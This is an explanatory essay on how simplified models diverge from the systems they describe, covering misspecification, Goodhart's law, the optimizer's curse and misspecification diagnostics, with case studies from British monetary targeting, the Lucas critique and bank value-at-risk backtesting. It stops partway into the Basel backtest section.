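# When simplified models diverge from the systems they describe, and how the divergence is detected

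## Simplified models, misspecification and Goodhart's law

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world, from which people derive predictions. The part it describes is its target system. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas, equations for the numbers of predators and prey, and a small wooden car in a wind tunnel. Models also inform important decisions outside science. Central banks consult them before changing interest rates, fisheries ministries before setting catch limits, and commercial banks when deciding how much capital to hold against losses.

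Almost every model includes idealizations, which are assumptions that the modeler knows to be false but makes to keep the problem tractable. For example, physicists calculate with point masses and frictionless planes, and economists model markets in which everyone is fully informed. Omission is different because it need not make a description false. Assuming that planets are perfect spheres is an idealization, but a table of their positions is true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about them.

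Plenty of idealizations do no harm. Real ice has a little friction, and a calculation that ignores it still comes out nearly right for a puck sliding a short distance. People who use such a calculation rely on a kind of continuity: the closer the real system comes to the ideal one, the closer its behavior should come to the prediction. Often it does, though there are exceptions, some of them in the theory of phase transitions. (Whether false assumptions count against a model at all, so long as its predictions succeed, is an old dispute.)

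The risk grows when people use the model's predictions to choose actions. Searching for the action with the best predicted result tends to lead to conditions where nobody has checked the assumptions, and it favors options whose results the model overestimates. The economist Charles Goodhart made an early remark of this kind about monetary policy in 1975. Such failures are now commonly grouped under the name Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target."

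### Misspecification

Most models have parameters, which are numbers fitted to data. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generates the data. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of the problem in physics, write the condition as P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}, meaning that the true process P* is not among the processes P_θ that the model can produce as its parameters θ range over their allowed values Θ. They count hidden causes as part of the process, so a model that yields the right data by the wrong mechanism is also misspecified. Almost every useful model is misspecified by this strict definition. Users care about the narrower problem of divergence, which is a difference between what the model implies and what the target system does that is large enough to matter for their use of the model.

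The review sorts the errors by source. Structural errors are flaws in the theory, such as a missing variable, the wrong functional form or a mistaken account of what causes what. In 1998 two teams of astronomers trying to measure how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up, and their model had no term for that. Numerical errors come from the computing, for instance when a simulation is too coarse to resolve small features. Distributional errors are wrong assumptions about randomness, such as assuming bell-shaped noise when extreme values are common. Observational errors come from the instruments and from the selection of what gets observed. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to measure neutrinos traveling faster than light because of faulty equipment in its timing system.

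All of these can look alike to someone examining the data, who sees only that predictions and observations disagree. OPERA's result could in principle have meant a structural error in physics, and researchers needed extra checks to trace it to the clock.

Fitting a model does not bring such errors to light. The usual method, maximum likelihood, selects the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable, and if the model is correct the estimate closes in on the true value as data accumulate. The econometrician Halbert White asked what happens when the model is wrong. As White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber, the estimate still settles down. Write g for the true distribution of the data and f_θ for the model's. The estimate converges to the value θ* that maximizes

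E_g[log f_θ(x)],

the average log-probability that the model assigns to data drawn from the truth. Maximizing this is the same as minimizing E_g[log g(x) − log f_θ(x)], known as relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, goes through the derivation for students and describes θ* as the best approximation to the truth that the assumed model allows. The ordinary formula for the standard error does fail, and statisticians have a replacement for it, but even a correct standard error only says how close the estimate is to θ*. A stable and precise estimate is therefore no evidence for the assumptions behind it.

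O'Hagan (2016), *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives the example of a machine that turns effort x into work. Friction takes a growing share, so the true output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). An analyst who ignores friction fits a line through the origin, y = βx, to estimate the machine's efficiency of 0.65. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at 0.605 if the measurements cover efforts from 0.1 to 2, at 0.565 if they cover 0.1 to 4, and at 0.529 if they cover 2 to 6. With 91 measurements in the range from 2 to 6, the estimate was 0.528 with a standard error of 0.007, about seventeen standard errors below the true value. More data would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

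One remedy is to add an unknown function, called a discrepancy term, to the model to account for the difference between the line and the machine. Predictions inside the range of the data then become good and improve with more data, but predictions far outside that range do not. The efficiency β also stays uncertain however much data is collected, because for any value of β, some discrepancy function makes the sum match reality perfectly. Only knowledge from elsewhere can separate the efficiency from the discrepancy, for example that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort rises.

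### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that the yield of a field is 10x − x², where x is the amount of fertilizer. Yield peaks at 25 when x is 5 and falls to zero when x is 10. An agronomist who does not know this formula has measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 2, and fits a straight line to them by least squares. The line is about 8x + 0.67. By most everyday standards this is an excellent model, because its error is never more than 0.67 on yields that run up to 16, and it accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the measurements.

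The agronomist now uses the line to find the best amount of fertilizer, subject to an upper limit on x. The line slopes upward, so the answer is always the limit.

| Upper limit on x | Amount chosen | Predicted yield | True yield | Best true yield within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 40.7 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 64.7 | 16 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 80.7 | 0 | 25 |

With a limit of 10, the agronomist expects about 81 and harvests nothing. The field follows the same rule at 10 as at 1, but the gap between line and curve, x² − 2x + 0.67, is small between 0 and 2 and grows roughly with the square of x after that. The search ended where the gap was widest because an upward-sloping line has its maximum at the point farthest from the measurements, where the missing x² term matters most. Distribution shift is a change from the conditions in which a model was fitted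 to those in which it is used, and here the optimization itself caused it.

A least-squares line fitted over any other stretch of the curve, from a to b, has slope 10 − (a + b). An agronomist with data from 4 to 6 would conclude that fertilizer has no effect, and one with data from 8 to 10 would conclude that each extra unit reduces yield by 8 units. All three would be reporting their data correctly. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) treats this as a general property of misspecified regression, in which the fitted slope depends on where the inputs lie, and points out that a wrong model looks well specified over a narrow enough range. A reader can easily see that the ranges differ when there is only one input, but with a dozen inputs the same effect can make studies disagree for no visible reason.

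### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The agronomist wanted high yield but maximized predicted yield, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy caused by optimization. The amount of damage depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how hard someone searches or selects for a high score on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms.

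- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will tend to get players who are better than average and worse than their height suggested.
- Extremal: selection leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned low down misleads anyone who applies it high up.
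- Causal: the action taken on the strength of the relationship alters it. A developer who fills a windy area with windmills may slow the wind that made the area attractive.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the proxy. In colonial India, so the story goes, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

The fertilizer line is an extremal case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a nearly identical one, a low-degree polynomial whose missing higher terms are small in the observed region and large in the region that selection moves toward. They distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the target system follows a different rule past some boundary, as in the wind example. The distinction has some practical importance because better use of the existing data might have revealed the curve in the fertilizer response, whereas even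 a large amount of data from below a regime boundary may contain no sign of what happens above it.

The regressional and extremal kinds can occur when someone only picks among existing options. The causal kind requires an intervention, and the adversarial kind requires a second party. In practice the kinds mix, as when a bounty changes what people do and their actions move the system into a new state.

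### The optimizer's curse

Arithmetic is most useful for the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this kind in *The Optimizer's Curse*, for analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate.

In an example with 1,000 options, each has a true value and an estimation error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An option's score is the sum of the two, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so an option's true value is on average half its score, which makes the winning option worth about 2.3 on average. Somebody who takes the top score at face value therefore expects, on average,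 twice the value they get, even though no individual estimate was biased.

With ten options the figures are 2.2 and 1.1, and with a million they are 6.9 and 3.4. Searching more widely still finds better options, but the disappointment grows along with the gain.

Even a few options are enough to produce this disappointment. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect shrinks when the true values differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, up from 0.22 in the original paper. The earlier figure came from an error in their simulation, which a consultant named Tim Nieman pointed out to them.

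Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the chooser in these examples is not making a bad decision. Taking the highest score is right when all the errors are equally large, but the forecast of how well the choice will turn out is wrong. Similarly, in the winner's curse in auctions, the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what one would have expected beforehand. In the example with 1,000 options, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If some estimates were much noisier than others, the noisier ones would need to shrink more, and the ranking could change.

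The halving depends on a model of the errors, though, and that model can be misspecified as well. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much depends on it. Let the goal and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options whose proxy exceeds a high bar m, the goal then averages about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

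With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2, the same halving as before. Raising the threshold keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the options above the threshold falls toward zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

Selecting for high proxy scores stops being benign when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. A very high score then most likely reflects a very large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors also tend to occur with low values of the goal. In that case, the average value of the goal among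 the selected options falls to its minimum as the score required for selection rises. Whether searching harder for high scores helps, does nothing or does damage therefore depends on the rarest errors, which may not appear in a sample of a few hundred ordinary options.

*Embedded Agency* compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning. A Bayesian correction would in principle cover both, but for extremal failures it needs a reliable probability distribution over what happens under conditions nobody has observed, which is hard to obtain.

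### Checking a model against data

The oldest check is to look at the residuals, the differences between the observations and the fitted values. If the model is well specified, they should look like noise. The residuals from the fertilizer line instead form a pattern, because the true yield lies below the line at both ends of the range and above it in the middle. This would be obvious on a plot without measurement noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, detection depends on the test's power, the probability that it detects a fault of a given size. With 20 measurements between 0 and 2, a standard test for curvature at the 5% level would detect the curvature about 25% of the time, and with 100 measurements about 85% of the time. A single measurement at x = 5 would be stronger evidence of the misfit than all of these, since the line predicts 40.7 there and the true yield is 25.

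Much the same applies to held-out data. An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with data that were not used to build or tune it. If the agronomist sets aside a random fifth of the measurements, the line will predict them about as well as it fits the rest, because they come from the same narrow range. Setting aside everything above 1.5 is a harder test. A line fitted from 0 to 1.5 is never off by more than 0.38 in that range, but it is off by 1.38 at x = 2. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting data this way, along physically meaningful boundaries. Cosmologists fit their standard model to light from the early universe and use it to predict observations of the late universe. The predicted present rate of expansion disagrees with direct measurements, and nobody has settled whether the model or the measurements are at fault.

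Another check is to simulate data from the fitted model and see whether the real data stand out. One version trains a classifier to tell real from simulated data. If it does better than chance, the model is detectably wrong. The usual Bayesian version is the posterior predictive check. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that this check tends to be too lenient when the same data are used to fit and test the model. Held-out data would fix this, but they map the ground beneath a region from the travel times of seismic waves, and these measurements depend on one another so strongly that a clean held-out set is hard to construct.

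Simulated data also help in judging the tests. White noticed that the uncertainty of a maximum-likelihood estimate can be calculated in two ways that agree if the model is correct, so a clear disagreement is a sign of misspecification. Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari (2026), in *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests*, built two tests on this idea for models that infer students' skills from exam answers. They fitted such a model to the answers of 536 middle-school students to 15 fraction problems and used it to generate 500 artificial classes of 134 students. The model is correct for these data, so they could measure the false-alarm rate by counting how often the tests raised an alarm. To measure power, they generated data from the full model and fitted versions with one or more skills deleted. Both tests did well on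 both measures, though the results are weaker evidence that the tests would detect faults other than deleted skills.

In a closure test, the analyst chooses the true values, generates data from them and checks whether the analysis recovers them. This catches mistakes in the method, but not mistakes that the simulated data share with the model. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger form of the test, from a project that estimates properties of the universe from the positions of galaxies. The project trained neural networks on 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogs, then tested them on 500 more from the same simulator and 1,500 from two others with different modeling choices. On the catalogs from the other simulators, one version of the analysis gave biased estimates of how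 strongly matter clumps together. On the real galaxies, networks that had trained equally well gave noticeably different answers, a hint that the real data lay outside the range of what the simulator had produced.

Other analyses in the same project, which summarized the galaxies differently, had reported no such problem. Pierre and colleagues suspect that those analyses may have had weaker checks rather than sounder models. They illustrate this with an example that uses two measured quantities. The simulator produces points in one region of the plane, while real observations follow a different distribution that partly overlaps it. An observation outside the simulator's region shows that the simulator is wrong, but one inside it can't reveal the error, however large, and cosmologists have only one universe to observe. Even an observation outside the region can go unnoticed if the analyst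 checks one quantity at a time, because each value may be ordinary on its own.

More data would help with that, but only up to a limit, because all these checks compare the model's output with observations, and different mechanisms can produce the same observations. For this reason, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues hold that no diagnostic can confirm a model. A pass means that the tests applied, with whatever power they had, did not detect a problem under the conditions the data came from.

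A failed test can mislead in the other direction. With enough data, a classifier will detect differences far too small to affect the quantity of interest, and its accuracy is a poor guide to their size. In the fertilizer example, 100 noisy measurements would probably reveal the curvature that the straight line misses. A farmer who can afford at most 5 units of fertilizer would still choose the right amount using the straight line, though the harvest would fall well short of the forecast. A farmer who can afford 10 would lose the whole crop by following the same line.

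## Money targets and the Phillips curve: relations that changed when policy relied on them

People in an economy, unlike the field in the fertilizer example, make their own forecasts and act differently when policy changes, so a relationship estimated under one policy may fail under the next. The case that gave Goodhart's law its name comes from British monetary policy in the early 1970s.

### The demand for money in Britain

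A money-demand equation relates the amount of money that people and companies want to hold to their incomes, the price level and interest rates. If the equation is stable, a central bank can use it to work out how fast money will grow at a given interest rate, or which interest rate will slow it down. Needham's *The 1981 Budget*, a history based on official papers, recounts how a group of Bank of England economists began testing this idea in 1968, at first hostile to it but later persuaded. Their final report, written mainly by Charles Goodhart, concluded in 1970 that growth in the money stock should be a chief intermediate objective of policy.

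In September 1971 the government adopted a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which rested partly on this work. It abolished the ceilings on bank lending and ended the agreement by which the large banks had fixed their interest rates. Interest rates were now supposed to control broad money, or M3, which consists of cash and nearly all bank deposits. In March 1972 the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by about 20% over the following year to support the government's economic plans without a significant rise in interest rates. Officials made this forecast an unpublished target, but M3 grew by 27%. The next year's target was at most 15%, and M3 grew by 25%.

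The Bank's own economists then tested the equations. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), a team led by Graham Hacche fitted them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equations assume that the money people want to hold depends on real income, prices and interest rates, and that each quarter people close a fixed share of the gap between the money they have and the money they want. The predictions used the actual values of income, prices and interest rates, and even the previous quarter's actual money stock, so bad forecasts of the inputs could not explain any failure.

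The equation for M3 predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. A sound equation should miss by that much about once in twenty quarters. If the errors were independent, the chance of eight such misses in ten would be less than two in a billion. The worst errors were for companies, whose holdings in the third quarter of 1973 differed from the prediction by more than 11%. The equation for M1, a narrower measure of cash and current accounts, had only two significant errors.

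Goodness of fit would have been a poor guide to how well the equations forecast. Hacche's equations, estimated on quarterly changes, accounted for between 27% and 70% of the variation. The same equations estimated on levels accounted for up to 98%, and nearly every coefficient was statistically significant, but their forecasts were worse.

Hacche considered whether the equations had been misspecified from the start, the coefficients had been badly estimated, or the economy had changed. The third explanation seemed the most important. After the reform, banks began competing on interest for large deposits and issued certificates of deposit, tradable receipts for large sums, so companies had a new reason to hold money. Adding the interest rate on these certificates to the equations made the companies' behavior easier to explain, though Hacche doubted that 1972 and 1973 would be a reliable guide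 to later years.

Goodhart drew the general lesson in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984. Econometric work on the 1960s had suggested that Britain's demand for money was stable enough to base part of monetary policy on, but experience had since shown that this relation was unreliable. In its original wording, Goodhart's law holds that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it for control purposes.

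The episode fits this wording only loosely. Policy put little pressure on the relationship because the prime minister, Edward Heath, resisted the higher interest rates needed to meet the M3 target. The relationship broke down mainly because the reform removed the controls under which economists had estimated it. This is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart.

The demand for money may also never have broken down. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor used data from 1964 onwards to estimate an equation that includes the interest paid on new high-interest checking accounts. The equation shows no sign of a break at the 1971 reform, and it forecasts well for the twenty quarters from 1981 to 1985. If Taylor is right, the older equations lacked a variable and people's underlying behavior stayed the same. This would have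 been little help to officials in 1971, because these accounts did not yet exist.

### The sterling M3 targets

From 1976 the government published targets for sterling M3, which excludes foreign-currency deposits. The table gives its growth in percent. The outcomes up to 1978–79 come from Needham and the later ones from Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. Target periods did not always match financial years, so the comparison is approximate.

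| Financial year | Target range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 9–13 | 8 |
| 1977–78 | 9–13 | 16 |
| 1978–79 | 8–12 | 11 |
| 1979–80 | 7–11 | about 10 |
| 1980–81 | 7–11 | 17.9 |
| 1981–82 | 6–10 | 14.7 |
| 1982–83 | 8–12 | 11.8 |
| 1983–84 | 7–11 | 8.0 |
| 1984–85 | 6–10 | 11.5 |
| 1985–86 | 5–9 | 16.7 |
| 1986–87 | 11–15 | 18.8 |

Growth ended above the range in six of the eleven years, and the success of 1982–83 came only after the government had raised the range.

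These misses count against a model only if someone was using one. Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, lists the Bank's evidence of stable money demand among the reasons for the targets. Hotson, who joined the Bank as a junior economist in 1978, disagrees. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), he argues that the targets never rested on an equation and served mainly to restrain government spending. An internal note of 1977 supports this, since it reports that no simple equation for M3 could be found. The 1972 target is therefore a clearer example of a model failing in use, while the later targets better show what happens to a proxy once policy targets it.

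The plainest case is a scheme nicknamed the corset, which was used on and off from December 1973 to 1980 and penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by moving business to places the statistics did not cover, such as overseas branches and the commercial bill market. According to Needham, the designers knew that the effect on the money figures was cosmetic. The Bank of England expected sterling M3 to rise by about 3% when the corset ended in June 1980, but it rose by 5% in July alone.

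That summer policy looked far too loose by the money figures, but Britain was in its worst recession for sixty years. Hotson reports that the Bank's Governor, Gordon Richardson, drew an analogy at the time with someone who sees frost on the trees, reads a high temperature on the garden thermometer, and concludes that the thermometer is broken. The government cut interest rates in July and again in November, although sterling M3 was still above its target range.

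By 1986 the next Governor was ready to give up on broad money. The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the text of a lecture, describes how the ratio of national income to broad money rose fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a sharp interruption in 1971–73, and then fell by 4% a year after 1980. Controls on banks had ended, competition had made deposits more attractive, and household debt had risen from around 40% of annual income to almost 70%. Inflation meanwhile fell from over 20% to about 3%, despite money growth that would have been a warning under the old relationship. The government set no target for broad money in 1987.

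Some equations that nobody used for control lasted longer. Hotson recalls that the Bank's most robust money-demand equation related banknotes to consumer spending and was used to tell the printing works how many notes to make. The M1 equation also held up through the 1970s. The government added an M1 target in 1982 and dropped it in 1984, when M1 was overshooting. The target may have weakened the equation, but banks were also changing the terms of their accounts in those years, so the target may have had little effect.

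### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) gave a general reason to expect such failures. The equations in large economic models summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the equations, so economists cannot safely use the old ones to predict its effects.

A small example shows the mechanism. Let m be money growth, measured from its usual average, and let y be the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that output responds only to money growth that people did not expect:

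y = b(m − expected m).

Suppose also that money growth tends to persist, and that people have learned to expect ρ times last period's value. Then

y = bm − bρm₋₁,

where m₋₁ is last period's money growth. An economist who regresses output on current and past money growth finds the coefficients b and −bρ. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the fitted equation is y = m − 0.8m₋₁. It fits well and forecasts well for as long as policy stays the same.

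If the government permanently raises money growth by one point, the equation predicts that output will be 1 point higher in the first period and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points higher in every period after that. A government that wanted a lasting gain of 2 points would conclude that it needed 10 extra points of money growth. But the 0.2 gain lasts only as long as people keep making the same mistake, expecting 0.8 points of extra money growth each period and getting 1. Once they expect the new policy, the gain is zero, and only the faster money growth and its inflation remain.

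In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster in years of low unemployment, a relationship that became known as the Phillips curve. By the 1960s many economists believed a government could use it to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment. American data seemed to support them. Between 1961 and 1969 unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5% while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation 9.1%, a combination that did not fit the curve. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off would disappear once people came to expect inflation, and their argument deserves more credit than an explanation found later because they made it in advance.

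The 1970s were an imperfect test, though, because the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have raised inflation and unemployment together under almost any theory. Economists such as Robert Gordon and Alan Blinder argued that much of the Phillips curve's failure came from missing variables, and that the curve worked tolerably well once it allowed for food and energy prices and for past inflation.

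The critique is also separate from the model in the example. In that model, only surprises affect output, so a slowdown in money growth that people know about and believe in does not reduce it. Britain came close to trying this in March 1980, when the government published four years of falling targets for money growth. Needham quotes the plan's main architect, Nigel Lawson, as basing the case for it on confidence and expectations. The recession, which had begun in 1979, deepened anyway. A defender of the model can reply that nobody had reason to believe targets that the government missed in the first year. Without a record of what people expected, the episode cannot show whether the model was wrong or people did not believe the targets.

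### Tests for a change in coefficients

The standard test for a break at a known date comes from Gregory Chow (1960). The analyst fits one regression to all n observations and records S, the sum of its squared residuals. Then the analyst splits the data at the suspected date and fits a separate regression to each part, which gives S₁ and S₂. With k coefficients in each regression, the test statistic is

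F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

Separate regressions for the two periods always fit at least as well as a single regression for both. If the coefficients did not change, the improvement should be small and F should be near 1. A much larger value is evidence of a break. When the later period is too short for its own regression, Chow's second version of the test compares the old equation's forecast errors with the size of error that its past fit would imply. Hacche's comparison was an informal version of this.

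The date of a possible break is often unknown. An analyst who picks the most suspicious moment on a chart and applies Chow's test there will find breaks far too often, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to compute the statistic at every possible date and take the maximum, and Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large that maximum has to be to indicate a break. For a single coefficient in a large sample, the 5% threshold is 3.84 when the date is known in advance and about 8.7 when the search covers the middle 70% of the sample. Detecting a break at an unknown date therefore takes a bigger break or a longer sample.

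The money-growth example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the government raises average money growth by g points, keeps everything else about its policy the same, and people learn of the change. Expected money growth is now 0.8m₋₁ + 0.2g, so output is

y = m − 0.8m₋₁ − 0.2g.

Both slopes are unchanged, but the constant has shifted by exactly the gain that the old equation predicted. Suppose also that other influences on output add noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the analyst knows the old coefficients exactly. If g is 5, the old equation overpredicts output by 1 point on average, and a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting this after 8 quarters. If g is 1, the average error is 0.2 points, and an 80% chance of detection takes 196 quarters, or 49 years.

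Another kind of test checks directly whether an equation survives changes of policy. The analyst models the policy variable, here money growth, finds the dates at which its behavior changed, and then checks whether the coefficients of the output equation changed at those dates. If policy shifted a great deal and the coefficients did not, the critique does not apply to that equation. Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard named this property super exogeneity in 1983.

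### Doubts about the critique's practical weight

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the literature citing Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence that the critique had mattered empirically. Many authors had invoked it but few had tested it, and equations that passed the super-exogeneity test were not rare.

The best reply is that the tests may lack the statistical power to detect a break. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated data from an artificial economy in which the critique holds by construction, and the super-exogeneity test usually failed to detect the problem in samples of realistic length. Glenn Rudebusch (2005) reached the milder conclusion that past changes in American monetary policy were probably too small to shift the fitted equations by an amount that standard tests could detect. Both results mean that failing to detect a break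 is weaker evidence that none occurred. Rudebusch's result also partly supports the skeptics, because a shift too small to detect may be too small to spoil a forecast.

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha (2003) turned this concession into a working rule. They call a policy action modest if it is small enough, compared with the usual variation in policy, that people would not conclude that the policy regime has changed. They argue that ordinary equations give reliable predictions for modest actions. The example above shows why. If the random part of money growth also has a standard deviation of 1, the economist's calculation applies equally to members of the public who hear no announcement and watch only the money figures. They would need about 49 years to detect a one-point rise in the average with the same power. Until they notice, they keep expecting too little and the lasting gain of 0.2 does occur,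 though an announcement could end it in a day.

The rule does not help with large changes that are meant to be noticed, which are the ones a government most wants advice on. For these, Lucas proposed modeling preferences and technology, which should not depend on policy, and deriving behavior from them. Central banks have since built many such models. These models are also idealized, with households that plan over long horizons and know how the economy works, and deriving behavior this way does not make them stable. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003) found that some of these forward-looking models were less stable across policy changes than the older equations they were meant to replace.

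### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can alter the outcome even if policy stays the same. Suppose firms set prices partly by the official inflation forecast f, so that inflation is 1 + 0.5f. A forecast of 4% produces inflation of 3%. If the forecaster then publishes 3%, inflation is 2.5%, and repeated corrections lead toward 2%, where forecast and outcome agree. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, chiefly that the public's reaction is continuous and bounded.

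Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, where the distribution of the data depends on the parameters of the deployed model. A model is performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the parameters. In the inflation example, the response must be below 1 in size. With a response of 1.5 instead of 0.5, each correction would move the forecast further from the self-consistent value.

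A stable model may not be the best one, because a different model might lead to data that are easier to predict or outcomes that people prefer. A stable model also passes an ordinary check of its predictions against outcomes. If a forecaster predicts 2% inflation every year and is right every year, that record is no evidence of what inflation would be with a different forecast, or with none.

A central bank's forecast can turn out wrong because the bank acted on it. If the bank forecasts 4% inflation, raises interest rates in response and gets 2%, the forecast may still have been sound. To judge it, economists have to work out what the model would have predicted with the interest rates the bank actually set.

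### Reviewing forecast errors at the Bank of England

The Bank of England faced this problem in public after 2021. In May 2021 it expected inflation to reach about 2.5% at the end of the year, but inflation kept rising and peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting, and his review appeared in April 2024.

Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks, and the pandemic and the rise in energy prices explained much of the decline. He was more critical of the Bank's forecasting tools. The software was out of date, and the main model, of a type that economists developed in response to Lucas, had serious shortcomings. Staff compensated with judgmental adjustments, which can hide a model's faults because the published forecast no longer shows what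 the model alone would have predicted.

One recommendation was that staff should routinely highlight significant forecast errors and their sources, paying particular attention to errors not explained by surprises in the forecast's standard inputs, such as energy prices and the path of interest rates. Hacche took the same precaution in 1974 by feeding true values into the equations. An error that remains after this correction is better evidence of a fault in the model, and a shifted constant would produce a run of such errors in the same direction.

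Bernanke also advised the Bank to put less weight on a single central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios. In May 2025 the Bank set out two, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation, and in November 2025 it began to publish a statement by each member of its rate-setting committee. Scenarios make it easier to discuss how a model might be wrong, but they are harder to score when they come without probabilities. The review recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which attached probabilities to ranges of future inflation and so let outsiders count how often outcomes fell inside those ranges.

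## Bank risk models: counting the days on which losses exceed the forecast

Large banks forecast their possible trading losses every day, and regulators score these forecasts by counting the days on which losses exceed them. Outsiders could score the Bank of England's fan charts in a similar way.

A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is the daily loss that its model predicts its trading positions will exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. If L is the next day's loss, the 99% VaR is the number for which P(L > VaR) = 0.01. A bank with a VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. VaR doesn't measure the size of the loss on those days, which could be $11 million or $1 billion. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let banks use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses, so a lower VaR means a lower capital requirement.

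One common method, historical simulation, recalculates the value of today's positions under the market moves of each of, say, the last 500 days. The fifth-worst result is roughly the 99% VaR. Another method assumes that gains and losses follow a bell curve and multiplies their standard deviation by 2.33.

Both methods assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. The second also assumes thin tails, so it can badly underestimate the chance of extreme losses. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, one such day would be expected about once in 10¹³⁵ years.

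Many models also assume stable correlations between markets. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, cites monthly figures for American and German assets. Their correlation was 0.09 when both markets rose and 0.52 when both fell, so holding both gave less protection when markets fell.

The last common idealization is that the bank can sell its positions. Regulators tried to allow for slow sales by requiring a ten-day VaR, and most banks calculated it by multiplying the one-day figure by √10, or about 3.2. This is correct if daily returns are independent and all follow the same bell curve, but neither condition holds. Danielsson thought multipliers of 1.5 and 6 were equally plausible.

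### The Basel backtest

The Basel Committee is an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national authorities turn into law. *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) introduced the Committee's backtest, a routine comparison of past forecasts with actual results. Each quarter, the bank counts the exceptions, the days on which its loss exceeded the VaR, over the past 250 or so trading days. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over that period.

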